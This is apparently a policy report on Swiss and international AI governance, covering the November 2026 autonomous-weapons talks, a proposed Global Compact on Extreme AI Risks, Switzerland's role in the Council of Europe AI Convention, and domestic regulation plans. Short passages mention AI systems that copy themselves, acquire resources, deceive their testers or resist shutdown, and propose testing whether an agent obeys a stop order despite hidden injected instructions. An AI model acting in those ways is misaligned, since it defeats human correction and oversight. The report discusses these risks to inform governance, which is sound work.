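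Some supporters of a ban doubt that such weapons can ever comply. Others object to letting a machine decide to kill even if it follows every rule. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, the GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger (2026), cited Pope Leo XIV's warning that machines have no moral conscience and cannot bear responsibility. Switzerland's test might allow a machine that harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but this moral objection would remain.

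A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning weapons that can't comply with the law and limiting the rest, for instance in where and for how long they may operate. Rickli and Knappe think a ban is unlikely because the major powers are rivals and the technology also has civilian uses, but that doesn't mean a ban would be wrong.

The review conference of 16–20 November 2026 went largely as they had forecast. Travers (2026) writes in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states were due to consider a possible basis for a future agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Switzerland was not among the seven, though a country can support negotiations without sponsoring the proposal.

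The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen negatively. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

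JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. Since one objection is enough to block stronger wording, it is hard to tell whether either country would have objected alone.

Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no country has a veto. The Assembly opened its own discussions in New York in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes this shift as part of a broader international effort on military AI. A treaty made there could set a standard that embarrasses countries that don't join, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

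### A proposed compact on extreme AI risks

On 6 July 2026 the GCSP helped launch a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The proposal appears in *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The report covers AI-powered cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. Loss of control includes systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive the people testing them.

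The compact would set minimum safeguards without creating a world regulator. At the launch, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, set out three things on which countries could agree:

- They could treat a model as high-risk if its training took more than about 10^26 to 10^27 operations.
- They could develop common standards for testing such models before release.
- They could keep a register of dangerous incidents.

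The proposed threshold is 10 to 100 times higher than the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The larger Apertus model would be roughly 15 to 150 times below it. A high threshold exempts universities and small companies, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the GCSP reposted, therefore favours regular reviews and considering what a model can do as well as its size.

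Strategic Foresight Group also wants countries that buy AI to use their market power. These countries could demand certificates, insurance or risk assessments before a foreign model enters their market. Switzerland could do this, but a company might skip such a small market unless larger ones made similar demands. The approach also comes too late for some of the worst cases, because a developer could lose control of a model during training or internal use, before any customer can refuse it.

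The case for the compact rests on the claim that governments already agree about the gravest dangers. The examples in the Forbes article are uneven, and they show more agreement about the dangers than about what companies must do. New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, while a US executive order of June 2026 asks only for voluntary early access to new models. Other examples are a bill still in draft and the internal framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

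The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) and the foundation ICT4Peace co-hosted the launch with the GCSP and Strategic Foresight Group. According to ICT4Peace, the heads of the IFRC, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons offered to help carry out the recommendations, as did representatives of African governments. None of the speakers ICT4Peace names represented the American or Chinese government, although one came from Concordia AI, an organisation in China.

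Greminger told the audience that AI "poses existential risks for the future of humanity" and that scientists had warned of losing control of autonomous systems. He called the compact a "rather light form of regulation", "common sense" and "highly urgent". The compact would presumably demand less of states than the binding agreement that Linda de Ventura's motion seeks. The GCSP has not formally adopted the proposal, and its launch notice, *The essential convergence* (2026), carries the usual disclaimer that the report's views are not necessarily those of the centre.

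*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, August 2026) argues that a shared interest in survival could bring rivals together, as it did over the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. These precedents are only partly encouraging. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and inspectors can count missiles, but no company has a substitute for advanced AI, and anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. A compact among willing countries would avoid the veto that weakened the November agreement on weapons, but it would achieve little if the countries with the leading AI developers stayed out.

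### Loss of control or military use?

The GCSP's recent publications on AI focus mainly on military matters and cyber operations, judging by their titles. In a list of 20 recent GCSP titles, ten are plainly about AI. Six of those ten concern military matters or cyber operations, and two concern superintelligence or extreme risks. The centre classes the latter two as external publications, and one of them is the Strategic Foresight Group report. Titles are a crude measure, since the paper by Rickli and Knappe also covers rogue agents.

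Greminger and the centre's researchers also differ on how urgent the danger is. Greminger's speech named biotechnology among the areas of most acute risk, while Rickli and Knappe placed biological risks from agents more than three years away and called both these and AI in nuclear command systems speculative. As a director who wants governments to act, Greminger has reason to stress the worst outcomes. The researchers advise armed forces, which gives them reason to separate existing threats from possible ones.

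Work on autonomous weapons doesn't automatically cover loss of control, even though both debates use the word "control". In arms control, it usually means that a person decides on an attack, whereas in AI safety it means that people can still correct a system or switch it off. A drone that attacks without human approval may be working as its designers intended, and an AI agent doing office work may resist shutdown without having a weapon.

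Swiss institutions could combine the two subjects fairly easily. The CSS, which advises the government, is at the same university as Florian Tramèr's group, which breaks AI defences. The GCSP's Polymath Initiative fellowship connects scientists with policymakers. A joint study could test whether an agent that drafts military plans obeys an order to stop, including when an attacker has hidden contrary instructions in its data. The results would help armies choose software and diplomats define human control.

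## How did Switzerland shape the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

Switzerland influenced international AI rules most clearly through Thomas Schneider, an official at OFCOM. He chaired the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Schneider wrote compromise proposals, but the United States and the European Commission largely decided the main disputes. The convention obliges governments to protect people whose rights AI affects. It contains no specific rules on severe risks from frontier AI, and it is not yet in force.

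### From a study group to a treaty

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty of its own. According to the OECD, Schneider belonged to its bureau, the small group that steered the committee's work. In December 2020 the committee published a feasibility study that favoured a new binding convention over voluntary guidelines or updates to older treaties. Most participants in a consultation the next year agreed, but were divided over whether to regulate companies directly and how strict enforcement should be.

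A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to write the treaty. Schneider chaired it from April 2022 to September 2024 (Schneider 2024, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). All 46 member states had a seat. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without a vote.

The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, deliberately delayed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews with participants and experts. The Commission was still working on the AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The committee agreed on a text on 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it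 on 17 May.

### What a chair can and cannot do

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gives a chair more control over how a committee works than over what it decides. The Secretary General drafts the agenda in close consultation with the chair, but the committee has to adopt it. When several proposals cover the same subject and their order is in doubt, the chair decides which comes first.

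The chair can't decide alone who attends. New observers normally need the committee's unanimous consent, though the Committee of Ministers can admit them by a two-thirds majority if the committee doesn't agree. The chair also can't push a text through by a narrow vote, because committees that ministers set up for a single task vote only on procedure. On substance, they make a unanimous recommendation or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions.

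Schneider's most useful power was drafting. After delegates had gone through an early draft, he and the secretariat prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It combined provisions that delegates had provisionally accepted with proposals from Schneider, labeled as his. Delegates had to start from his wording, though they could reject it.

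The same rules gave the United States very little formal power. The committee could vote on an American proposal only if a member state sponsored it. American influence came instead from the possibility that the United States would refuse to sign.

### Should the treaty cover private companies?

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. In 2023 the United States proposed that it apply only to AI used by public bodies or on their behalf, as Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported. Each country could then opt in to covering private companies. American officials had little room to offer more, because Congress had not passed a general law on companies' use of AI. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies from the start and let countries opt out.

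By early 2024 the talks were deadlocked. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. Switzerland's delegation also favoured the opt-in model, Swissinfo reported.

The compromise is in Article 3 of the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024). Governments must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each government must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission had insisted on this declaration.

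This is a little stronger than the original American proposal, since governments that ratify the treaty can't ignore private companies altogether. But according to the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a government doesn't have to pass a law and may rely on voluntary measures. A government could therefore point to an industry code that companies are free to leave.

In an open letter, more than 90 NGOs and academics, including AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, had called for the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors. One signatory, the University of Zurich political scientist Karsten Donnay, told Swissinfo, "We either include everyone or no one." PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full. Opinio Juris' legal analysis *Understanding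 the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that the duty is too unclear to make the law predictable.

Schneider replied to such criticism in an essay for Chatham House, arguing that Europe can't simply transfer its human rights system, with its own convention and court, to a global treaty. He argued that more countries would join if they could carry out the principles through their own laws. That explains why the text is flexible, but he didn't answer the objection that private companies develop most of the AI systems in question.

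### An exemption that Washington did not want

The positions were reversed on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover and the EU did not. Hoxtell's interviewees said that American officials expected other countries to treat the convention as a global standard. If it covered security agencies, a government that uses AI for repression would have to accept limits on those agencies in order to join. The Commission had no mandate to agree to this, because EU governments had insisted during the AI Act negotiations that national security remain their responsibility.

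The EU's position prevailed. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the "understanding" that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, a condition NGOs had pressed for. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, in wording borrowed from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so it does not cover the military AI discussed in the Geneva weapons talks.

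Despite the exemption, the treaty still covers ordinary police work that doesn't involve national security. It also covers systems with both security and other uses when an agency uses them for something other than national security. For example, the treaty would cover face recognition software that police use to find a burglar, but a government could exempt the same software when its intelligence service uses it to follow a suspected spy. The government itself would usually decide whether a use counted as national security.

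AlgorithmWatch warned that this could become a cover for abuses, and PACE proposed narrowing the exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. Schneider's Chatham House essay doesn't discuss the subject. His usual argument, that flexibility keeps non-European countries on board, would be weak here because the most important of those countries wanted the stricter rule.

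### Who was allowed to draft?

The committee gave the drafting to a group that only governments could join. NGOs, academics and companies could comment in the plenary meetings. Governments wanted to work faster and speak more freely, and they were worried about leaks. The Commission at first preferred an open process but gave in when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

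Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank, called the exclusion a "red flag". Swissinfo pointed out that civil society had taken part in negotiating the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The drafting group's papers were also confidential, so NGOs could not consult their members about them. NGOs often had little time to respond as well. Hoxtell concludes that the arrangement went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for civil society to participate meaningfully.

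Schneider defended the closed group, telling Swissinfo that delegates "need an environment they feel comfortable in" if they are to compromise. In the Chatham House essay, he added that the states that might join should write the treaty because their governments would have to get it through parliament. He also pointed out that everyone else could propose changes before and after each drafting meeting. The rules did not allow Schneider to admit the NGOs on his own, but his public defence makes him partly responsible for keeping them out.

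The NGOs still achieved some changes from outside the group. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with passages on the environment in the explanatory report. Companies were also shut out but had less reason to object. Their attendance fell considerably after July 2023, when they could see that the treaty would place few direct duties on them. Not every NGO was disappointed with the result. Global Partners Digital's *The world’s first treaty on AI* (2024) welcomed the draft as a significant step forward.

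### Was the chair too close to the Americans?

In early 2024 Swissinfo asked in a headline whether Schneider was a "US stooge". The article cited a Euractiv report in which unnamed participants accused him and the secretariat of promoting the arguments of the United States and other observers while setting aside opposing ones. Euractiv also suggested that a diplomatic success would help the Swiss politician Alain Berset become the Council of Europe's Secretary General, as he later did.

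Schneider rejected both claims. He said every side accused him of neglecting its position, and that as a moderator he could not express his own opinions. He also said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. He said his mandate required a global approach, because a treaty made only for Europe would leave it a "closed club". Swissinfo found that the terms of reference required a "global view of the subject" but did not require the committee to attract as many signatories as possible.

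The accusation is hard to judge because its sources are anonymous and may have wanted a stricter treaty. The Swiss delegation did share the American position on companies. But Germany, France and several other EU countries also thought wide participation mattered more than strict rules, so Schneider could have steered towards a flexible text without favouring Washington. The United States also lost the argument over national security.

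A better criticism is that the strategy has achieved less than its supporters hoped. Five of the 11 non-member states that took part have signed, including the United States, but none has ratified. US ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies partly to win over the United States, which may never be bound by the treaty. Governments that want stricter rules can still declare that they will apply the treaty to companies in full.

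### What governments must do

The convention places duties on governments, which must pass them on through their own laws and institutions. It doesn't create new human rights. Its principles are human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation, and governments choose how to put them into practice.

The more concrete duties are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a city uses software to help decide who receives housing benefit, and it turns down a woman who believes she qualifies. If the software can significantly affect her human rights, the government must make sure that:

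- someone has documented how the system works and how the city uses it
- she can get enough information to contest the decision
- she can complain to a competent authority
- procedural safeguards protect her, which according to the explanatory report should include review by a human

Article 16 of the treaty requires governments to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include monitoring, keeping records, repeating the assessment over a system's lifetime and, "where appropriate", testing it before first use. Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights.

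This last duty is weaker than Schneider's earlier comments suggested. In February 2024, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) described the planned treaty as a call for a global ban on practices such as mass surveillance, and quoted him as saying it would send a "clear signal". The final text lists no banned practices. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned in March that the draft lacked clear prohibitions, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

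Countries mostly enforce the treaty themselves. Each must have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money, and must report within two years of joining to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of countries that have ratified. The conference can make recommendations but can't fine anyone, and countries settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means. A Swiss resident with a complaint would therefore turn to Swiss authorities and courts.

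### How HUDERIA works

To help governments carry out the risk assessments, the committee published a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. The name stands for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment, and the Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute in London. It has four parts, which the city could apply to its housing software like this:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, officials collect information on what the software is for, how its developers built it and where the city will use it. They look for ways it could harm people's rights, and may conclude that AI is the wrong tool for the job.
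2. In the stakeholder engagement process, they ask people whom the software could affect, such as applicants and tenants' groups, what might go wrong.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, they judge how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. Wrongly refusing benefit to a family that then loses its home would rank far above a delayed letter.
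4. In the mitigation plan, they decide how to prevent or reduce the harms, starting with the worst, and how people can seek redress.

The officials then repeat the work when the software or its use changes. HUDERIA is voluntary, and countries that haven't signed the treaty can also use it. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course in June 2025. That shows some interest, but not how many authorities have assessed a real system. Hoxtell warns that the method's flexibility could lead to inconsistent results. Two cities might examine the same software and disagree about whether it is safe to use.

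HUDERIA suits a system with a known purpose and identifiable users. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee every use or consult everyone the model might affect.

### Little on severe risks from frontier AI

The convention doesn't mention biological weapons, large cyber attacks or loss of control over AI. It sets no threshold for computing power or dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't require developers to test their most capable models before release. The convention binds only governments, so a company that trained a model able to help terrorists would not violate it, though the company might still break the law in some countries.

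Several exemptions also matter more for frontier AI than for housing software. The treaty doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work that worries safety researchers happens at this stage, when a company trains a model and tests it internally. Once the company makes the model available, the treaty's requirements should in principle extend to its design and development. But governments can exempt national security uses, and most frontier developers are private companies, for which "other appropriate measures" are enough.

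A government that wanted to use the convention against severe risks would still find some support in it. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would plainly affect the right to life, so the government could include such dangers in its risk assessments. The article on reliability mentions security, and the explanatory report recommends that developers make systems "secure and safe by design". The report also says that, where appropriate, human oversight should ensure that a system has built-in constraints it can't override and responds to its operator, a condition alignment researchers would recognise. However, that passage is about systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

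Two provisions could become more useful later. Countries that ratify must exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that come up in research. They could use these exchanges to warn each other about a dangerous capability before a model's release. The preamble also allows for further agreements on specific issues, so a protocol on frontier AI is possible, and it would probably be easier to negotiate than an amendment, which takes effect only when every party has accepted it. But a protocol would be of limited use without the United States, and China took no part in the negotiations.

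### Signatures and ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Fifteen of the 20 states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey were the only Council of Europe members outside the EU that had not signed.

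Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if four more countries had ratified at the end of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

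Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Switzerland, which favoured leaving this choice to each country, has not yet made a declaration. It must make one when it ratifies the convention, and it has to adapt its own law before it can ratify.

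### How much credit does Switzerland deserve?

Hoxtell finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations and shaped the main provisions. The outcomes of the disputes support this finding. The United States got most of what it wanted on companies, the Commission got what it wanted on national security, and the closed drafting group suited the United States, the United Kingdom and several EU governments. Switzerland's position on companies matched the outcome, but so did those of Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The threat not to sign probably mattered more than Swiss support.

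Schneider probably deserves more credit for there being a treaty at all. The negotiators had about a year of serious talks to reconcile the EU, which was finishing its own AI law, with an American government that could not regulate companies. A less experienced chair might have let the stalemate of early 2024 drag on past the US election that November, after which an American signature would have been much less likely. But participants also had their own reasons to finish, so it is hard to know how much the choice of chair mattered.

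Schneider's influence on the wording is easier to check, because the 2023 working draft marks the provisions he proposed and a researcher could compare them with the final treaty. Wording that survived unchanged, and that neither the United States nor the European Union had asked for, would be good evidence of his own contribution. It would still be unclear how much of that contribution was Swiss policy, because a chair is supposed to serve the whole committee, not the government that employs him.

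## How does Switzerland plan to regulate AI at home?

Switzerland plans to adapt its laws to the Council of Europe's AI Convention and to encourage industries to adopt voluntary codes. A draft act should go out for consultation in spring 2027 and is unlikely to take effect before about 2030. The plan mostly concerns how authorities and companies treat people when using AI, and it does not assign anyone to test the most capable models.

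### The choice in February 2025

In 2019 a federal working group concluded that existing law was sufficient for AI and advised against a national AI strategy. The Bundesamt für Justiz, the Federal Office of Justice, has since found that the situation has changed greatly, because public bodies and companies use AI in many more areas and both the AI Convention and the EU's AI Act now exist. In November 2023 the Federal Council asked for an overview of its options. The result was BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) (BAKOM is OFCOM's German abbreviation), which sets out three approaches, each going further than the one before:

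- Switzerland could carry on as before. Federal offices would amend the laws in their own fields when they saw a need, with no coordinated approach to AI.
- It could ratify the AI Convention. In a minimal version, public authorities would have more extensive duties than companies. In a fuller version, both would have similar duties.
- It could ratify the convention and also follow the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. This might make it easier to sell Swiss products in the EU, but would mean a great deal of regulation.

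On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose a form of the second approach. It wants to ratify the convention and, where necessary, amend the laws for individual sectors such as health care and transport. Rules for all sectors will cover only central matters of fundamental rights, such as data protection. The draft act should show how close companies' duties will come to those in the fuller version.

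The choice fits the government's aims of helping innovation, protecting rights and raising trust, since the first approach would have left known gaps and the third would have burdened companies most. BAKOM found that Swiss law already protects democratic processes adequately, but that rules on transparency and legal remedies need to go further. Swiss law also lacks a general framework for assessing the risks of AI systems. The impact assessments required by the Data Protection Act only partly fill this gap. There is also no effective way to supervise compliance with the convention.

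The convention would apply to private companies only where fundamental rights apply between private parties. The classic Swiss example is equal pay for women and men. Rules based on the convention could therefore cover an employer whose software underrates female applicants, but perhaps not a developer whose model helps someone make a weapon.

### A binding track and a voluntary one

The justice department is drafting the act with DETEC and the foreign ministry. The Federal Council did not name risk assessment among the act's main subjects in February 2025, but OFCOM now lists it. This may not be a change of plan, since the convention requires such assessments anyway. Risk assessment is the part of the act most relevant to AI safety, but its value will depend on whether "risk" includes severe harm to society or only harm to the rights of individuals.

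OFCOM coordinates the voluntary measures, such as industry standards and codes of conduct. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of OFCOM's first results, which were a survey of federal offices and a toolkit for voluntary codes. The toolkit offers model text at three levels of detail and suggests how an association or company can draw up its own code. The plan for carrying out the voluntary measures is still to come.

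The main argument for voluntary measures is speed. In February 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister who heads DETEC, discussed them with people from politics, business, academia and civil society. According to the Swiss Federal Administration's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), the participants broadly welcomed combining laws with voluntary measures, because laws usually take several years. They looked in particular at ideas for self-regulation in the media and energy industries.

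Swiss law already uses similar methods elsewhere. Wenger Vieli gives the example of employers declaring that they pay women and men equally. But in 2025 BAKOM thought that self-regulation by companies would probably not satisfy the convention without government measures. Voluntary codes also apply mostly to companies that use AI. A publisher can promise to label AI-generated pictures, for example, but that doesn't change the model that produced them.

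### When could a law take effect?

The Federal Council originally wanted a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. The consultation is now due in spring 2027, a delay of only a few months, but most of the work comes afterwards. Apart from the start of the consultation and the election, the dates below are estimates:

1. Spring to summer 2027: cantons, parties and interest groups have at least three months to comment.
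2. Late 2027 to 2028: the Federal Council revises the draft and sends it to parliament, probably together with the convention. Voters elect a new parliament in October 2027, so some of the members now learning about AI may no longer be there to vote on it.
3. 2028 to 2029: the two chambers debate the act until they agree on one text.
4. Late 2029: opponents can try to force a referendum. A national vote would add several months.
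5. 2030 or later: the act takes effect, once the government has written the detailed ordinances. Switzerland could ratify the convention at about the same time.

The AI act could easily take longer. The last major revision of the Data Protection Act went out for consultation in December 2016 and took effect in September 2023. At that pace, the AI act would take effect around the end of 2033. Lawmakers therefore have to write rules in 2027 for systems that nobody has built yet, which is a reason to avoid tying the rules closely to today's technology.

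### General-purpose models don't belong to a sector

The plan contains no general classification of AI systems by risk. Wenger Vieli says this leaves unclear how Switzerland will treat uses that the EU prohibits, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work. The firm still welcomes the government's approach, because it will take time to see which rules are needed.

Regulating by sector works best when an AI system has one purpose, and is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in hospital software. Health law can govern how a hospital uses AI, data protection law covers the patients' records, and criminal law applies to whoever carries out an attack. None of these clearly obliges the developer to test the model for hacking ability before releasing it. This gap illustrates Wenger Vieli's finding that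 Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks.

BAKOM's paper, written to guide the Federal Council's choice of approach, concentrated on legal questions and covered developments only up to autumn 2024. It left out several other subjects, including *Sicherheit*, a German word that covers both safety and security, and so gave the Council no analysis of severe risks from frontier AI.

A motion on sexualised deepfakes shows that Swiss politicians can agree on stricter rules for developers. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Raphaël Mahaim of the Greens responded with a motion that would require providers of generative AI, before putting a product on the market, to assess whether it could create such images and to build in safeguards if it can. A new body would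 check their work and could impose penalties. The National Council adopted the motion without a vote in June 2026, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). The Federal Council supports it, but the Council of States still has to agree.

A law on dangerous capabilities could use the same three elements: assessment before release, safeguards and an independent check. But it would be harder to enforce, because it takes specialists to judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, whereas anyone can recognise a sexualised picture. It would also be harder to pass, because the worst risks from frontier AI have not yet materialised, whereas deepfakes had already harmed people when Mahaim filed the motion. Either law would face the problem that nearly all the developers are abroad.

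### No Swiss body tests frontier models

No federal body evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the government's published plans don't assign the task to one. Several existing or proposed bodies have related tasks:

| Body | Status | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Competence Network for AI (CNAI) | Running since 2022 | Helps federal offices share knowledge about their AI projects |
| Test environment at the federal IT office | Planned as of 2025 | Lets federal offices try out AI applications |
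| Canton of Zurich's "innovation sandbox" | Five projects, 2022–2024 | Tries out AI projects to learn what rules they need |
| Supervision under the AI Convention | To be set up by the planned act | Checks whether the convention's obligations are met |
| Checking body for deepfakes | Proposed in Mahaim's motion | Reviews providers' safeguards against one kind of content |

The supervisory body could come closest if parliament gave it a broad mandate and technical staff. With a narrow mandate, it would handle complaints about unfair decisions and have no reason to test a new model from OpenAI or Google.

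Swiss members of parliament had already raised the idea of a specialised authority in 2024, when they asked about a federal centre for AI systems and an AI office. They also asked how the Federal Office for Cybersecurity deals with incidents caused by malfunctioning AI. In 2025, BAKOM noted that some countries had created AI safety institutes, and that Britain had earmarked over £100 million for its AI authorities and regulators.

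A small team at a Swiss institute could check published test results, repeat some of the tests and advise ministries that want to buy a model. It could recruit from ETH and EPFL and use the Alps supercomputer. This would cost far less than copying the British institute, though the team would have to compete with the salaries AI companies pay in Zurich. There are also reasonable objections to a Swiss institute, since Britain already tests frontier models and companies have little reason to give a small country early access.

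### What the auditors found

The Federal Audit Office (Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle) examined how well prepared the federal administration is to use AI, as part of a joint exercise by audit offices in ten European countries. Its report, *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), finds that federal offices have started well over 100 AI projects, including a pollen monitoring network, an energy dashboard and several chatbots. Nobody knows the exact number because registering projects is voluntary.

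The auditors considered the government's overall framework sound but found it had little connection with these projects. The competence network did not receive enough extra resources after ChatGPT appeared, and spent most of its time answering enquiries and keeping lists. It had specialist contact points for only two subjects, algorithms and law. The auditors also saw a large risk of "shadow IT", meaning tools that staff use without permission, such as a free chatbot into which an official pastes a confidential file.

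The most relevant finding for safety is that the administration had no risk check designed for AI. Officials defended this by saying that the legal consequences depend on how AI is used, and they planned to adapt the existing security checks. The federal guidelines on AI were too general to help project teams spot practical risks. However, the most dangerous combination, language models with access to sensitive data, was still at the prototype stage.

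The Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle made no formal recommendation because so much related work was under way. The Federal Chancellery has since proposed strengthening the competence network without creating new committees, in its *Konzept zur Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*. Swiss IT Magazine reported in September 2026 that the administration had only CHF 2 million for the measures in its AI strategy and had dropped two of them. Six months earlier, the administration had been looking for suppliers of data and AI services worth CHF 57 million. The two budgets serve different purposes, but the administration appears to be spending much more on using AI than on coordinating its use.

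### Business, rights groups and parliament

The business federation economiesuisse calls the government's approach far-sighted. It particularly likes industry agreements and wants a "Swiss way" that remains compatible with EU rules. Rights groups pushed for more regulation. In 2024 a broad coalition organised by AlgorithmWatch warned that AI can discriminate and called on the Federal Council to act. BAKOM cites this appeal as one sign of growing demand for clearer law. The plan spares business a Swiss version of the AI Act and gives rights groups rules on discrimination and transparency.

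Frontier AI attracted little attention in this debate until autumn 2026. According to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026), members of the National Council from every parliamentary group asked the government on 2 October to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit. They want Switzerland to work towards international minimum standards for the most capable models. The Federal Council supports Mahaim's domestic motion on deepfakes but opposes Linda de Ventura's motion for a binding international agreement on severe risks.

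The new parliamentary group on AI, with about 30 members, could connect the two debates. According to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026), its founders deliberately set it up ahead of the consultation and the summit. Its president, Dominik Blunschy, wants good conditions for innovation and "clear guardrails" where necessary. The group planned its first event for the winter session of 2026. Its two supporting organisations, Salesforce and swissAI, have an interest in how companies use AI, so members may have to raise the testing of frontier models themselves.

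### Forty citizens at EPFL

In November 2025 a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland considered what the country should do about AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose the participants. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery, which made the group more representative of the population in age, sex, education and political views.

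The survey suggests that the public has concerns about AI that the planned act does not cover. Some 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 50% for biased or unfair decisions. Malicious uses such as hacking worried 81%. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, respondents most often picked data protection, but about 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. But only about one in ten of those contacted replied, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

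On the first weekend, the 40 participants heard from experts and two members of the National Council, then chose which issues to address. On the second, they wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a national AI strategy, a new federal AI office to define and carry it out, an independent audit body to check whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules, and a task force against cybercrime. In the preamble, they called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They did not propose testing frontier models, though the audit body or the federal office could take this on.

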